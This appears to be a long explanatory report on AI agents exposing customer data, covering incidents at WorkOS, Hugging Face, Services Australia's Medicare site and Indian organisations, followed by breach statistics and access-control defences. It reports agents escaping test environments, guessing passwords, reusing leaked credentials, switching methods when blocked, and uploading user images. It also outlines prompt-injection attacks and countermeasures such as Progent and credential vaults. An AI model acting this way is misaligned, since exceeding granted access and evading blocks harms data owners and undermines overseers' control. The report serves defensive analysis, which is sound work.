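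Suppose a developer at the retailer builds a page where sales staff can look up customers. She sets the password to "test" while she works on it and forgets to change it when the page goes live. Anyone on the internet can open the page, but for a year nobody does. Then a university group asks an agent to compare delivery times at online shops. The agent can't find the retailer's figures on the public site but comes across the staff page. It guesses the password and can read 2 million customer records.

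The university group never gave its agent access to those records and doesn't know that the page exists. The retailer created the excess access that the agent found, but it doesn't know about the agent, so neither party is in a good position to prevent the incident.

Google's Gemini got into three real companies' systems in a similar way during a security test in May 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central. The test's target was a fictional company, but its web address belonged to a real one, and a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Gemini guessed passwords for one company's systems and used credentials from a public code repository for the other two.

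In July, OpenAI agents left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gulf News' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* reports that they also entered exposed accounts on four other services. One account belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that customer had published an interface that let anyone run code without logging in.

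### An exposed sales tool at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user management software to other software companies. Its sales and support staff looked up customers in an internal tool that combined data from the CRM, the support desk and customer conversations. In October 2026, a security researcher's agent copied records from this tool in bulk.

The researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A person sets the goal, and ARTEX's agents plan and carry out the attack. The researcher's agent left its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS, which the researcher had not intended to test.

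WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to October 25. On October 30, the agent retrieved records in bulk. That day, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. WorkOS traced the queries to the tool and closed it to the public, but the agent had already finished copying the records.

Most of the data concerned business customers:

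- names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers
- account histories and information about sales
- summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations
- information about how customers used WorkOS's products

A limited number of the support messages also contained email addresses of the customers' own users, who may never have heard of WorkOS. In its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS reported no evidence that the agent had reached the production services it runs for customers. It also warned that details of past conversations could help a fraudster write a convincing message.

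WorkOS identified four gaps in its own controls:

| Gap | What WorkOS found | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Anyone on the internet could send requests to the internal tool | The agent could reach the tool |
| Weak credential | The live tool accepted a predictable credential meant for development | The agent could log in |
| No rate limit | The tool did not restrict how many requests a caller could send | The agent could copy records in bulk |
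| Late detection | Monitoring missed the activity for five days | The copying ended before anyone reacted |

The company had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not this one. The tool was also an unusually valuable target because one login gave access to data from several systems. In the earlier bound on records lost, combining the systems raised N, the missing rate limit raised r, and the late detection raised t.

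WorkOS first described the incident in a bulletin as part of a rise in attacks that use AI agents. After reading the bulletin, the researcher contacted the company and accepted responsibility. The attribution is well supported because WorkOS and an independent forensics firm matched the company's logs to request details, timestamps and other traces that the researcher supplied between November 3 and 5. The incident also shows how little a victim can learn alone, since the logs recorded what the agent did but not why anyone had started it.

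WorkOS reports that the researcher deleted all the data and shared none of it, which is harder to check. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* points out that the company is passing on the researcher's assurance. A log can show that records left, but not that someone later deleted every copy.

No one has published how the agent left its test environment either, so outsiders can't judge whether the researcher set up the environment badly or the agent got past a sound one. WorkOS's description of the impact doesn't include the number of customers or records affected.

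### Records read without anyone noticing

On October 15, 2026, India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, issued a "critical" advisory about AI agents. Several AI companies had told the agency that their agents had reached live systems of Indian organizations during research and evaluation. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*, the agents read business records containing personal data and confidential material.

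The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organizations had left in application configurations and public code repositories, or through cloud roles with too many permissions. A cloud role is a set of rights that a program takes on when it runs in a cloud service. If the retailer published its delivery tracker's code with the CRM password still in it, an agent reading the code for another purpose would have what it needed to get into the CRM.

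None of the affected organizations had noticed, probably because a working credential doesn't set off an alarm, as Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Aryan (2026) in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*.

However, the Indian cases can't show how often victims notice, because CERT-In learned of them from the AI companies. An organization that caught the intruder itself might have reported an unknown hacker, and its case would not be counted among these. Hugging Face did notice, and had already reported the July intrusion to the FBI when OpenAI contacted it, according to Lowenstein Sandler. WorkOS also noticed, though late, because of the agent's heavy traffic. An agent that reads a few records with a valid password produces much less activity to notice.

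Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that CERT-In also found agents had recovered the same exposed credential and reused it in separate operations. An AI company therefore doesn't solve the problem by stopping one agent, because the next agent can find the same credential. Only the owner can cancel it, and in these cases the owner didn't know anyone had used it.

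The size of these incidents is unknown. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that CERT-In did not say how many organizations or records were involved. CERT-In also did not name the organizations, the AI companies or the models. The personal data may have belonged to customers, employees or suppliers.

### A research task that ended on a government server

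An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government system without using anyone's password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's website of statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. A flaw in the site's public reporting interface let the agent run instructions on the server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

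OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the Australian authorities also said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data, and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments. According to the official account, the agent gained unauthorized access but exposed no customer records.

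The security company Asymmetric Security reached a more cautious conclusion after studying the agents' activity using only public data. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* reports that some of the traces had expired, so the analysts could not rule out access to sensitive data. The missing traces are not a sign that patient data leaked.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out, but August is better supported than an earlier date. AI Central claims that the company waited three months after detecting the access, which would mean it knew almost immediately. The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* also gives August.

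OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its team first recorded it. The email went to an address where the public can report security problems, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on September 23.

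At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about unintended actions by its agents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI was now monitoring models in real time during tests and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

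### User images on public hosting sites

Agents can also send customer data from their own company to another organization's servers. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so the sites did not display them publicly, but anyone who had a link could open the image.

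The ChatGPT user images that OpenAI's agents posted online came from people who had allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI had separated the images from the users' accounts and run them through a privacy filter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*. The agents sent some of this training and evaluation data to outside services. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that most of the data they transferred did not come from users.

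In this case the agents had legitimate access to the images, and their mistake was sending them out. They may have done so because many online tools accept a picture only as a web address, so an agent using one has to upload the picture somewhere the tool can fetch it. If so, the agents exposed the images during what they treated as a routine step, much as the coding assistant sent passwords to an outside model just by reading a file.

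PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes statements in which OpenAI called the transfer "not an appropriate use of this data" and said that its methods and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to users. The step that protected users' identities also prevented OpenAI from warning them that their pictures had leaked. A name removed from a file's details may still appear in the picture, for example in a photo of a letter.

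The hosting sites had removed most of the images by late September. OpenAI declined to tell reporters whether the images contained sensitive information. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that the company also declined to say whether they showed real people. The count of 53 images may rise, because OpenAI expected its review of past agent activity to take months.

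### Old weaknesses or a new problem?

Much of the evidence suggests that these incidents were ordinary security failures. CERT-In traced every agent-driven incident it had observed to conventional lapses, such as keys left in source code and forgotten test interfaces. WorkOS concluded that the missing controls would have mitigated or prevented its breach. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super sophisticated". A simple scanning program or a curious teenager could have found the WorkOS tool. Criminals now use ARTEX too. On this view, agents only shorten the time until someone finds a gap that the owner should have closed anyway.

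The claim about speed is plausible but less well supported. CERT-In said that AI found and exploited weaknesses faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers. The press reports include only one measured change, a drop from days to a few hours between entry and final impact, and it comes from a criminal campaign, not from the agents under evaluation. At WorkOS, five days passed between the first confirmed access and the bulk copying, a pace that a human intruder could easily match.

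Poor security explains how the agents got in, but not why an agent with a question about medical spending tried to enter a government server. A human researcher who couldn't find a figure would normally ask the agency for it or leave it out. Asymmetric Security found that the agents changed their methods when a site blocked them. Agents in the tool experiments also turned to more powerful tools after errors, but here the agents were trying to get past a block on another organization's site.

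A small company whose data wouldn't interest most thieves may still be at risk from an agent, which may try the company's systems because they seem to contain one number it needs. The agent's activity may also be hard to interpret. The analysts reported that the agents switched quickly between tools, which made their activity harder to group, and that their goals looked innocent.

An agent doesn't need goals of its own to do any of this, as Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) notes about WorkOS. In the Hugging Face incident, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached systems tied to the test it was supposed to solve. This suggests that it kept working on its assigned task after leaving the test environment.

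The Medicare case is stronger evidence of a distinct problem than the WorkOS and Gemini cases, because the agent's task was ordinary research. The other two incidents were largely failures to contain attack software, which testers had a duty to contain long before agents existed. ARTEX, the agent at WorkOS, is designed to break into systems, and it broke into the wrong one. Gemini's test used an address that belonged to a real company.

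Such behavior can be very rare and still cause many incidents. If one agent run in ten million entered another organization's system, a billion runs would produce 100 cases. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had informed more than 100 organizations as a result, so the rate could be about that low. This estimate is rough because the review was unfinished and several runs may have entered the same organization's system.

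*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July incident, discusses both security and misalignment, the company's term for agents acting in ways people did not intend. CERT-In also addressed both, advising organizations to find and cancel exposed credentials and AI developers to block any network access that a test doesn't need.

Both are needed because the retailer can close its staff page but can't contain a university's agent, and the university can't fix the retailer's password. For a company trying to protect its customers, the exposed credential is the more urgent problem, because fixing it keeps out criminals as well as stray agents. But fixing credentials would not have helped the ChatGPT users, whose images were uploaded to hosting sites that accepted them in the normal way, and only OpenAI could have stopped those transfers.

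## How often these incidents happen and what they cost

The incidents described so far became public because a researcher, a victim or an AI company reported them. Security companies have collected public reports, surveyed staff and studied breaches to estimate how common and costly such incidents are. None of their figures gives the chance that a particular agent will expose customer data in a given year.

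### Collections of public reports

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes 7,246 records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The data security company Cyera collected them from the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue), the OECD's monitor, the security press and posts by practitioners. A language model cleaned and grouped the records, and people then reviewed the results and verified 344 cases as relevant to companies. In 188 cases, an autonomous AI system did harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

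Data exposure makes up between 5% and 12% of the cases, depending on which totals one uses. Halamish and Tokarev list 22 cases of exposed data or secrets, 59 of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, and 137 of other damage, almost half of it deleted data or code. These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the article later gives 18 data cases instead of 22.

Some cases also fit the subject only loosely. The data category includes 3.7 million customer records from the Sears chatbot, but according to the article, these were readable through a publicly accessible database or interface, so no agent had to misuse its access. The damage category includes driverless taxis that stopped in traffic.

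Leaks may be more common than the low share of data cases suggests, because a leaked record may leave no visible sign, while a deleted database can stop a business within minutes. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favors public and dramatic incidents.

The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a jump from December, which they attribute to companies letting coding agents work unattended. Greater press attention could produce the same jump. The collection also doesn't include the number of agents in use, and 188 harmful cases would be alarming among 10,000 agents but reassuring among 100 million.

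### Surveys of security staff and developers

Surveys at least have a known number of respondents. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of security staff and developers by 1Password, a password management company. Teleport, which sells access controls for computer infrastructure, published *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran two more surveys. Zenity paid for the one in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and Token Security paid for the one in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Both sponsors sell security for agents and helped write the questions.

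| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders, December 2025 | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
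| 1Password | 1,000 US employees, May and June 2026 | An incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities | 27% (33% of developers who use agents) |

The 1Password figure is lower partly because it comes from a different question. A non-human identity is any account or key that belongs to software, so the 33% includes incidents in which no agent took part. For example, an employee of the retailer could have answered yes if someone had stolen the password of its label-printing script. When asked about agents themselves, 19% of the developers who use them reported data leaks or privacy issues, though these did not necessarily involve customers.

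In the same survey, respondents at 41% of organizations said that agents had reached data nobody had approved, and 71% of respondents said that agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information. These findings are serious if accurate, but Atwell writes that nobody can offer more than a "best guess" about what agents access, and a third of the security and IT staff said they had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) repeats the claim that agents touched about twice as much data as anyone had approved. That comparison covers types of data, such as personnel files, rather than numbers of records.

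The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are harder to reconcile. Each covered the previous year, and they were conducted only a few months apart, so the periods mostly overlap. Yet the figure was 47% in one and 65% in the other. Random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about 7 percentage points by chance. Agent use may have grown quickly between the surveys, but different questions or respondents could also explain the gap. An online survey about agent security may attract people who have already had trouble with agents.

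Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) also reports that 61% of incidents exposed data, but The Paypers (2026) describes the same survey figure as 61% of the organizations that had an incident. If The Paypers is correct, about 40% of all the organizations surveyed had an agent expose data within a year, because 65% had an incident and 61% of those had data exposed.

There is reason to doubt this result. No respondent reported an incident without a business impact, although security teams normally also record problems they catch in time. Respondents may have remembered only the damaging incidents, or the questions may have led them to name some damage. Security Management (2026) reports that 71% of organizations in a Sophos survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders had an identity-related breach of any kind in a year. Agents alone are unlikely to have caused trouble almost as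 often as all misused logins and permissions together, so respondents probably counted smaller problems as agent incidents.

A loose definition can also produce two different figures from the same survey. In Zenity's survey, 53% of organizations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called such violations routine for "9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% of respondents who said violations never happened, including people who weren't sure.

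Other errors make the figures too low. Only 16% of respondents to that survey were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. In Token Security's survey, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and people can't report leaks by agents they haven't discovered. The surveys therefore contain errors in both directions, and there is no reliable way to tell which are larger.

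### Does least privilege explain 76% against 17%?

In a Teleport survey, 76% of organizations whose AI systems had more access than they needed reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task. Writing for the company in *2026 Research*, Pitts (2026) concludes that limiting access this way, known as least privilege, can reduce incident rates by up to 4.5 times.

Teleport doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but its other figures allow an estimate. Seventy percent of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same work. If these respondents formed the first group, the two groups' rates would combine to 58% overall, close to the reported 59%. The second group would then contain about 61 organizations, about ten of which had an incident. With numbers this small, the true rate for such organizations could plausibly be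 anywhere from 9% to 28%. Even 28% is far below 76%, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The two groups may differ in more than access. A company that uses AI throughout its business tends to give it wide access and also has more chances for something to go wrong. Incidents were much more common in financial services (84%) than in retail (40%), and Teleport itself suggests that the leading industries have simply adopted AI further. Hindsight may also affect managers' answers, because a manager whose agent has caused an incident is more likely to describe its access as excessive.

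Such figures don't establish cause and effect. In the same survey, organizations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, but becoming less confident is unlikely to prevent incidents.

Heavy AI use probably doesn't explain the whole difference in incident rates between over-privileged organizations and the others. If access had no effect, and 90% of heavy users had incidents compared with 10% of light users, rates of 76% and 17% would require about 83% of over-privileged organizations to be heavy users, but only 9% of the others. A split that extreme is possible but unlikely. Excess access may well cause some of the difference, but the survey can't show how much.

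The survey also can't show how many of these incidents involved customer data. Respondents described AI in infrastructure generally, and their most common worry was a wrong configuration. The 59% who reported an incident include 24% of all respondents who only suspected one. A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure the size of an incident, and narrow access helps most by limiting that size.

### What a breach costs

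The best-known cost figures come from an annual study conducted by the Ponemon Institute and sponsored and analyzed by IBM, which also sells security products. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% from the year before. The study covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026).

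About one in five of these organizations had an "AI-related" breach, which IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines as an attack on AI models or applications. This includes planted text that makes an agent leak records, as well as model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers without needing an agent. The definition doesn't include agents that overstep with no attacker involved, so IBM's figure would exclude all 188 of Cyera's cases.

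IBM's "AI-enabled" breaches are a different category, in which the attacker used AI, most often for deepfake impersonation, and the victim may not have had any AI of its own. They made up a quarter of malicious breaches and cost $6 million on average. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches.

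Of the organizations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. That share needs to be compared with how many organizations lacked them overall. IBM reports that only 40% of organizations used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. If both figures describe the same controls, then among 100 breached organizations, about 19 of the 60 without controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 2 of the 40 with them. The difference is large, but the objections to Teleport's comparison also apply here. "AI access controls" may also mean limits on who can use a model rather than on what an agent can reach.

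AI-related breaches rose in a year from 13% to 21% of the breaches studied, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The study included only organizations that had a breach, so 21% is not the share of all companies that had one involving AI. The share would also rise if more companies simply started using AI.

IBM's 2026 average cost of $5.89 million for prompt injection is probably based on few cases. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), prompt injection featured in 17% of the incidents involving AI models or applications. If that share stayed the same, the 2026 average comes from about 21 organizations, so a single very expensive breach could change it noticeably.

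*AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Kiteworks, gives average costs of $5.33 million for AI-related breaches and $4.70 million for those that didn't involve AI. But if 21% of breaches were AI-related and the rest weren't, these figures would give an overall average of $4.83 million instead of $4.99 million. The two groups evidently don't cover all the breaches in the way the comparison suggests.

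These averages also don't apply well to very large or very small leaks. The breaches in the 2026 study ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, and the retailer's 2,000,000 records are 17 times the upper limit. The 2025 edition put the cost of a customer record at $160. At that rate, a leak of 400 records would cost $64,000, and a leak of the whole database would cost $320 million. The $64,000 is probably too low because even a small leak requires an investigation, and the $320 million is probably too high because some costs don't grow with the number of records. Neither figure includes customers' own losses.

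### Which claims hold up and how to measure a real rate

There is good evidence that companies often give agents too much access. Respondents to several surveys reported this in answer to different questions, and technical studies of tokens and default permissions support it without relying on anyone's memory. It is also reasonable to conclude that agent incidents have affected many companies, and that companies whose agents have wider access report more of them. The evidence doesn't establish what share of companies has had an agent leak customer data, how far least privilege reduces that share, or what a typical leak costs.

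A real rate needs a count of incidents and a count of the opportunities for them:

incident rate = confirmed incidents ÷ tasks performed with access to customer data

OpenAI's review of its past agent runs comes closest to measuring how often these incidents happen, because the company knows roughly how many runs it searched. But the review covers only one company's research agents and counts many kinds of unintended actions.

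The retailer could estimate its own rate by having staff check a random sample of tickets for records that reached the wrong person. If n independent checks find no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For example, if staff checked 1,000 tickets and found nothing, up to 0.3% of tickets could still involve a leak, or 438 of the 146,000 tickets in a year. To measure much rarer incidents, companies would have to pool their results and use the same definition of an incident.

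Measuring the effect of least privilege would take an experiment. A software supplier with 1,000 customers could restrict the agents' access at 500 randomly chosen customers, then at the other 500 six months later. Choosing at random would make heavy users of AI about equally common in both groups. The supplier would have to look for leaks in the same way at all 1,000 customers and count the exposed records as well as the incidents.

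## Limiting what an agent's credentials can reach

A company can limit the damage when an agent exposes customer data by reducing the number of records the agent can reach. It can narrow the agent's credential, have the database filter the records it returns to the agent, or issue new permissions for each task.

### An inventory, an owner and a review

A company can't narrow access it doesn't know about. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend keeping a record of every connector. The record should list each connector's owner, provider, login type, data sensitivity, scopes, expiry date and how to replace its credential. Naming an owner matters most when a trial ends or an employee leaves, because someone then has to cancel the token.

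The entry for the retailer's support agent would show a shared service account, access to 2,000,000 records and no expiry date. A reviewer who saw this before launch could ask why an agent that handles 400 tickets a day needs that much access. The reviewer should also search the files and settings the agent can read for stray credentials like the token at PocketOS.

After launch, the owner can compare the permissions the agent uses with those it holds. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are still necessary, such as one the retailer needs only for a product recall. The retailer can remove such a permission if the owner can restore it quickly.

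### Where three sets of rights overlap

An agent that acts for someone should have only the access that three separate limits all allow:

effective access = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose the customer Ana Ortiz asks the retailer's agent when her parcel will arrive:

| Limit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Ana's rights | Her own contact details, orders and payments |
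| The agent's rights | Contact details and delivery data for all customers |
| The task's needs | The delivery status of one order |
| Overlap | The delivery status of Ana's order |

Ana's rights keep the agent from showing her a stranger's order. The agent's own rights keep it away from payments, which Ana may see but the retailer doesn't want an agent to handle. Limiting the agent to what the task needs protects the rest of her record if her ticket contains planted text she copied from elsewhere.

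An agent that signs in with an employee's login can do anything that employee is allowed to do. An agent that runs a nightly job has no user, so the company has to give it its own identity. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that every agent should have a dedicated identity with a specific scope. That scope has to be tighter when there are no user's rights to limit the agent's access.

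Access should also shrink when one agent passes work to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes adding delegation rules to the permission systems that companies already use for documents and code. When an agent asks to view a file, software checks whether someone has delegated that access to the agent. A planning agent can give each helper a separate, smaller delegation. In the ServiceNow attack, a simple agent recruited a more powerful one, which then used the employee's full rights. Under the proposed rules, if the employee had delegated only the sorting of one record, the second agent would have had no right to open others.

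### A token for one ticket

OAuth has an extension called token exchange, which lets a program trade one token for another with different limits. The retailer could use it like this:

1. Ana logs in to the retailer's website and receives a token that identifies her.
2. She opens a ticket. The support software sends her token and the agent's own token to the retailer's authorization server, and asks for permission to read delivery data in the CRM.
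3. The server checks both tokens and confirms that this agent may act for customers.
4. The server issues a new token that names Ana as the customer and the agent as the party acting for her. It works only at the CRM, allows only reading and expires after five minutes.
5. The lookup tool sends this token with its query, and the CRM returns only Ana's data.

N falls from 2,000,000 to 1 for that session. By the earlier bound, the agent can expose at most one record, however fast it works and however long the exposure goes unnoticed. Planted text could still make the agent request every customer's record, but the CRM would reject the request. The agent could still send Ana's details to the wrong address.

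The support software has to request the token, using the identity from the login. If the model could choose the customer, planted text could make it choose a different one. A ticket that arrives by email doesn't come with a login, so the retailer would first have to confirm Ana's identity by sending her a code or a link. The authorization server also has to be set up to limit what the token can reach, because the standard defines how to request an exchange but doesn't guarantee that the new token will have narrow access.

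A short token lifetime also limits the damage from theft. The intruder in the Drift breach used stolen tokens for at least ten days, whereas a thief who took Ana's token could use it for only five minutes. This protection disappears if the thief also gets a refresh token.

OAuth scopes usually describe a type of action, which is often too broad for an agent. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a permission to transfer money when the user only wants to send $100 to Bob. In their design, giving the agent a task authorizes only the operations that the task implies. Any other operation opens a permission dialog for the user, according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which evaluates PAuth. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

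Companies have traditionally given access by job role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this reason no longer applies, since an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. It also points out that even a highly capable agent can't misuse a credential that the company never issued. But narrow tokens require extra systems to manage them, complicate workflows and reduce the agent's independence, according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026).

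Even within one task, an agent can keep access after the step that justified it, which *Lingering Authority* (2026) calls "lingering authority." If Ana asks for a refund and then a new delivery date, the agent needs her payment data only for the refund. If its token covers the whole conversation, planted text that the agent reads later could still expose that data. The paper's system, Portico, grants a coding agent access for a single step and withdraws it when the step ends.

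### Rules inside the database

Step 5 of the exchange depends on the CRM returning only Ana's data. Many databases can enforce this with row-level rules. The retailer's order table has a column for the customer's number, and a rule makes the database return a row only if that number matches the customer in the current session. If the agent requests every order in the table, it receives only Ana's.

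This works even if planted text has completely taken over the agent, because the rule applies to whatever query the agent writes. It can still fail in several ways:

- The agent sets the customer number itself. Software outside the model has to take it from the verified token.
- The agent's account is exempt. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the owner of a table bypasses its row-level rules by default, and administrators always do.
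- Sessions share a connection. Many applications reuse database connections to save time. If the software doesn't reset the customer number, the next customer may receive Ana's orders.
- The data exists elsewhere. The rule doesn't protect an export of the table in cloud storage.

Row-level rules also don't hide individual columns within a row. If the retailer keeps staff notes in the same row as Ana's address, it has to hide the notes column separately or have the lookup tool leave it out. If the tool returns only a delivery date instead of the full record, it also keeps Ana's other details from the model's provider.

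### Keeping the secret away from the model

Agents can leak or misuse credentials they have read, as happened with the configuration file that a coding assistant opened ten times. Credential brokering prevents this by storing the credential in a separate service, often called a vault, so that the model never sees it. The agent prepares a request that names the connection to use but contains no password or key. The vault adds the credential only if the request is going to the approved address.

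Kenney and colleagues tested this method on September 27, 2026, using a vault made by Corvic. They work for Corvic and tested its production system, so the test wasn't independent. They ran code in the environment where Corvic's agents work and looked for credentials in its settings, in common file locations and in outgoing requests. They also contacted three services that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had sent those services a key, and two unrelated services that should not have received one.

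All 16 security checks gave the expected result. One was a successful request to GitHub, which showed that the absence of leaks wasn't due to a missing network connection. A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in a part of the request that the service didn't check. No key leaked, but the failure showed that a vault can store a credential safely and still be misconfigured.

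The authors describe their sample as small and don't present the result as a pass rate. They didn't test what happens when an approved address redirects a request elsewhere, or when an attacker has taken over the approved service.

A vault hides the key but doesn't reduce the number of records the agent can reach. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. They judged that a vault lowered the threat from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the threat from over-privileged connectors only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions, but the difference makes sense. If the retailer's agent can read 2,000,000 records through a vault, planted text can make it request them even though the key stays hidden.

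A vault also puts many credentials in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for applications on its platform. Credentials stored in a vault therefore still need to be narrow and short-lived.

### Permissions written for each task

The retailer can write a fixed rule for support tickets because each one concerns one known customer. A general office assistant's tasks vary more, since it might summarize emails in the morning and book travel in the afternoon. Several research systems try to work out the right permissions for each task automatically.

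*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a list of allowed tool calls based on the user's request. Each entry can restrict both the tool and the details of the call, such as who may receive a message. Ordinary software then checks every call against the list and blocks anything that isn't on it.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says:

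1. The first list allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, sent over Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Software detects that this would widen the agent's access, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent learns the correct Slack name. The model limits posting to that name, and the change takes effect automatically because it only narrows access.
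4. A planted instruction in another email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The list has no entry for sending email, so the software blocks the call. If the planted text persuades the model to propose such an entry, that change also needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second test set, ASB, it cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

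These results came from a setting that approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial list and every proposed expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of changes widened access, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, both to run the agent and to write the lists. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only allowed calls, or one that changes what the agent writes in its reply.

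*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's protection is only as good as its lists, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen them. The approval step addresses the second problem if the approver recognizes a bad change.

Other systems differ in who writes the permissions and when they take effect:

- MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that it works out which OAuth scopes include others, assigns costs to them and uses an optimization program to choose a sufficient set, which the user then approves. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that software enforces the permissions at each tool call.
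- AgenTRIM checks the tools' interfaces before the agent runs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, it then filters the available tools at every step and validates the calls.
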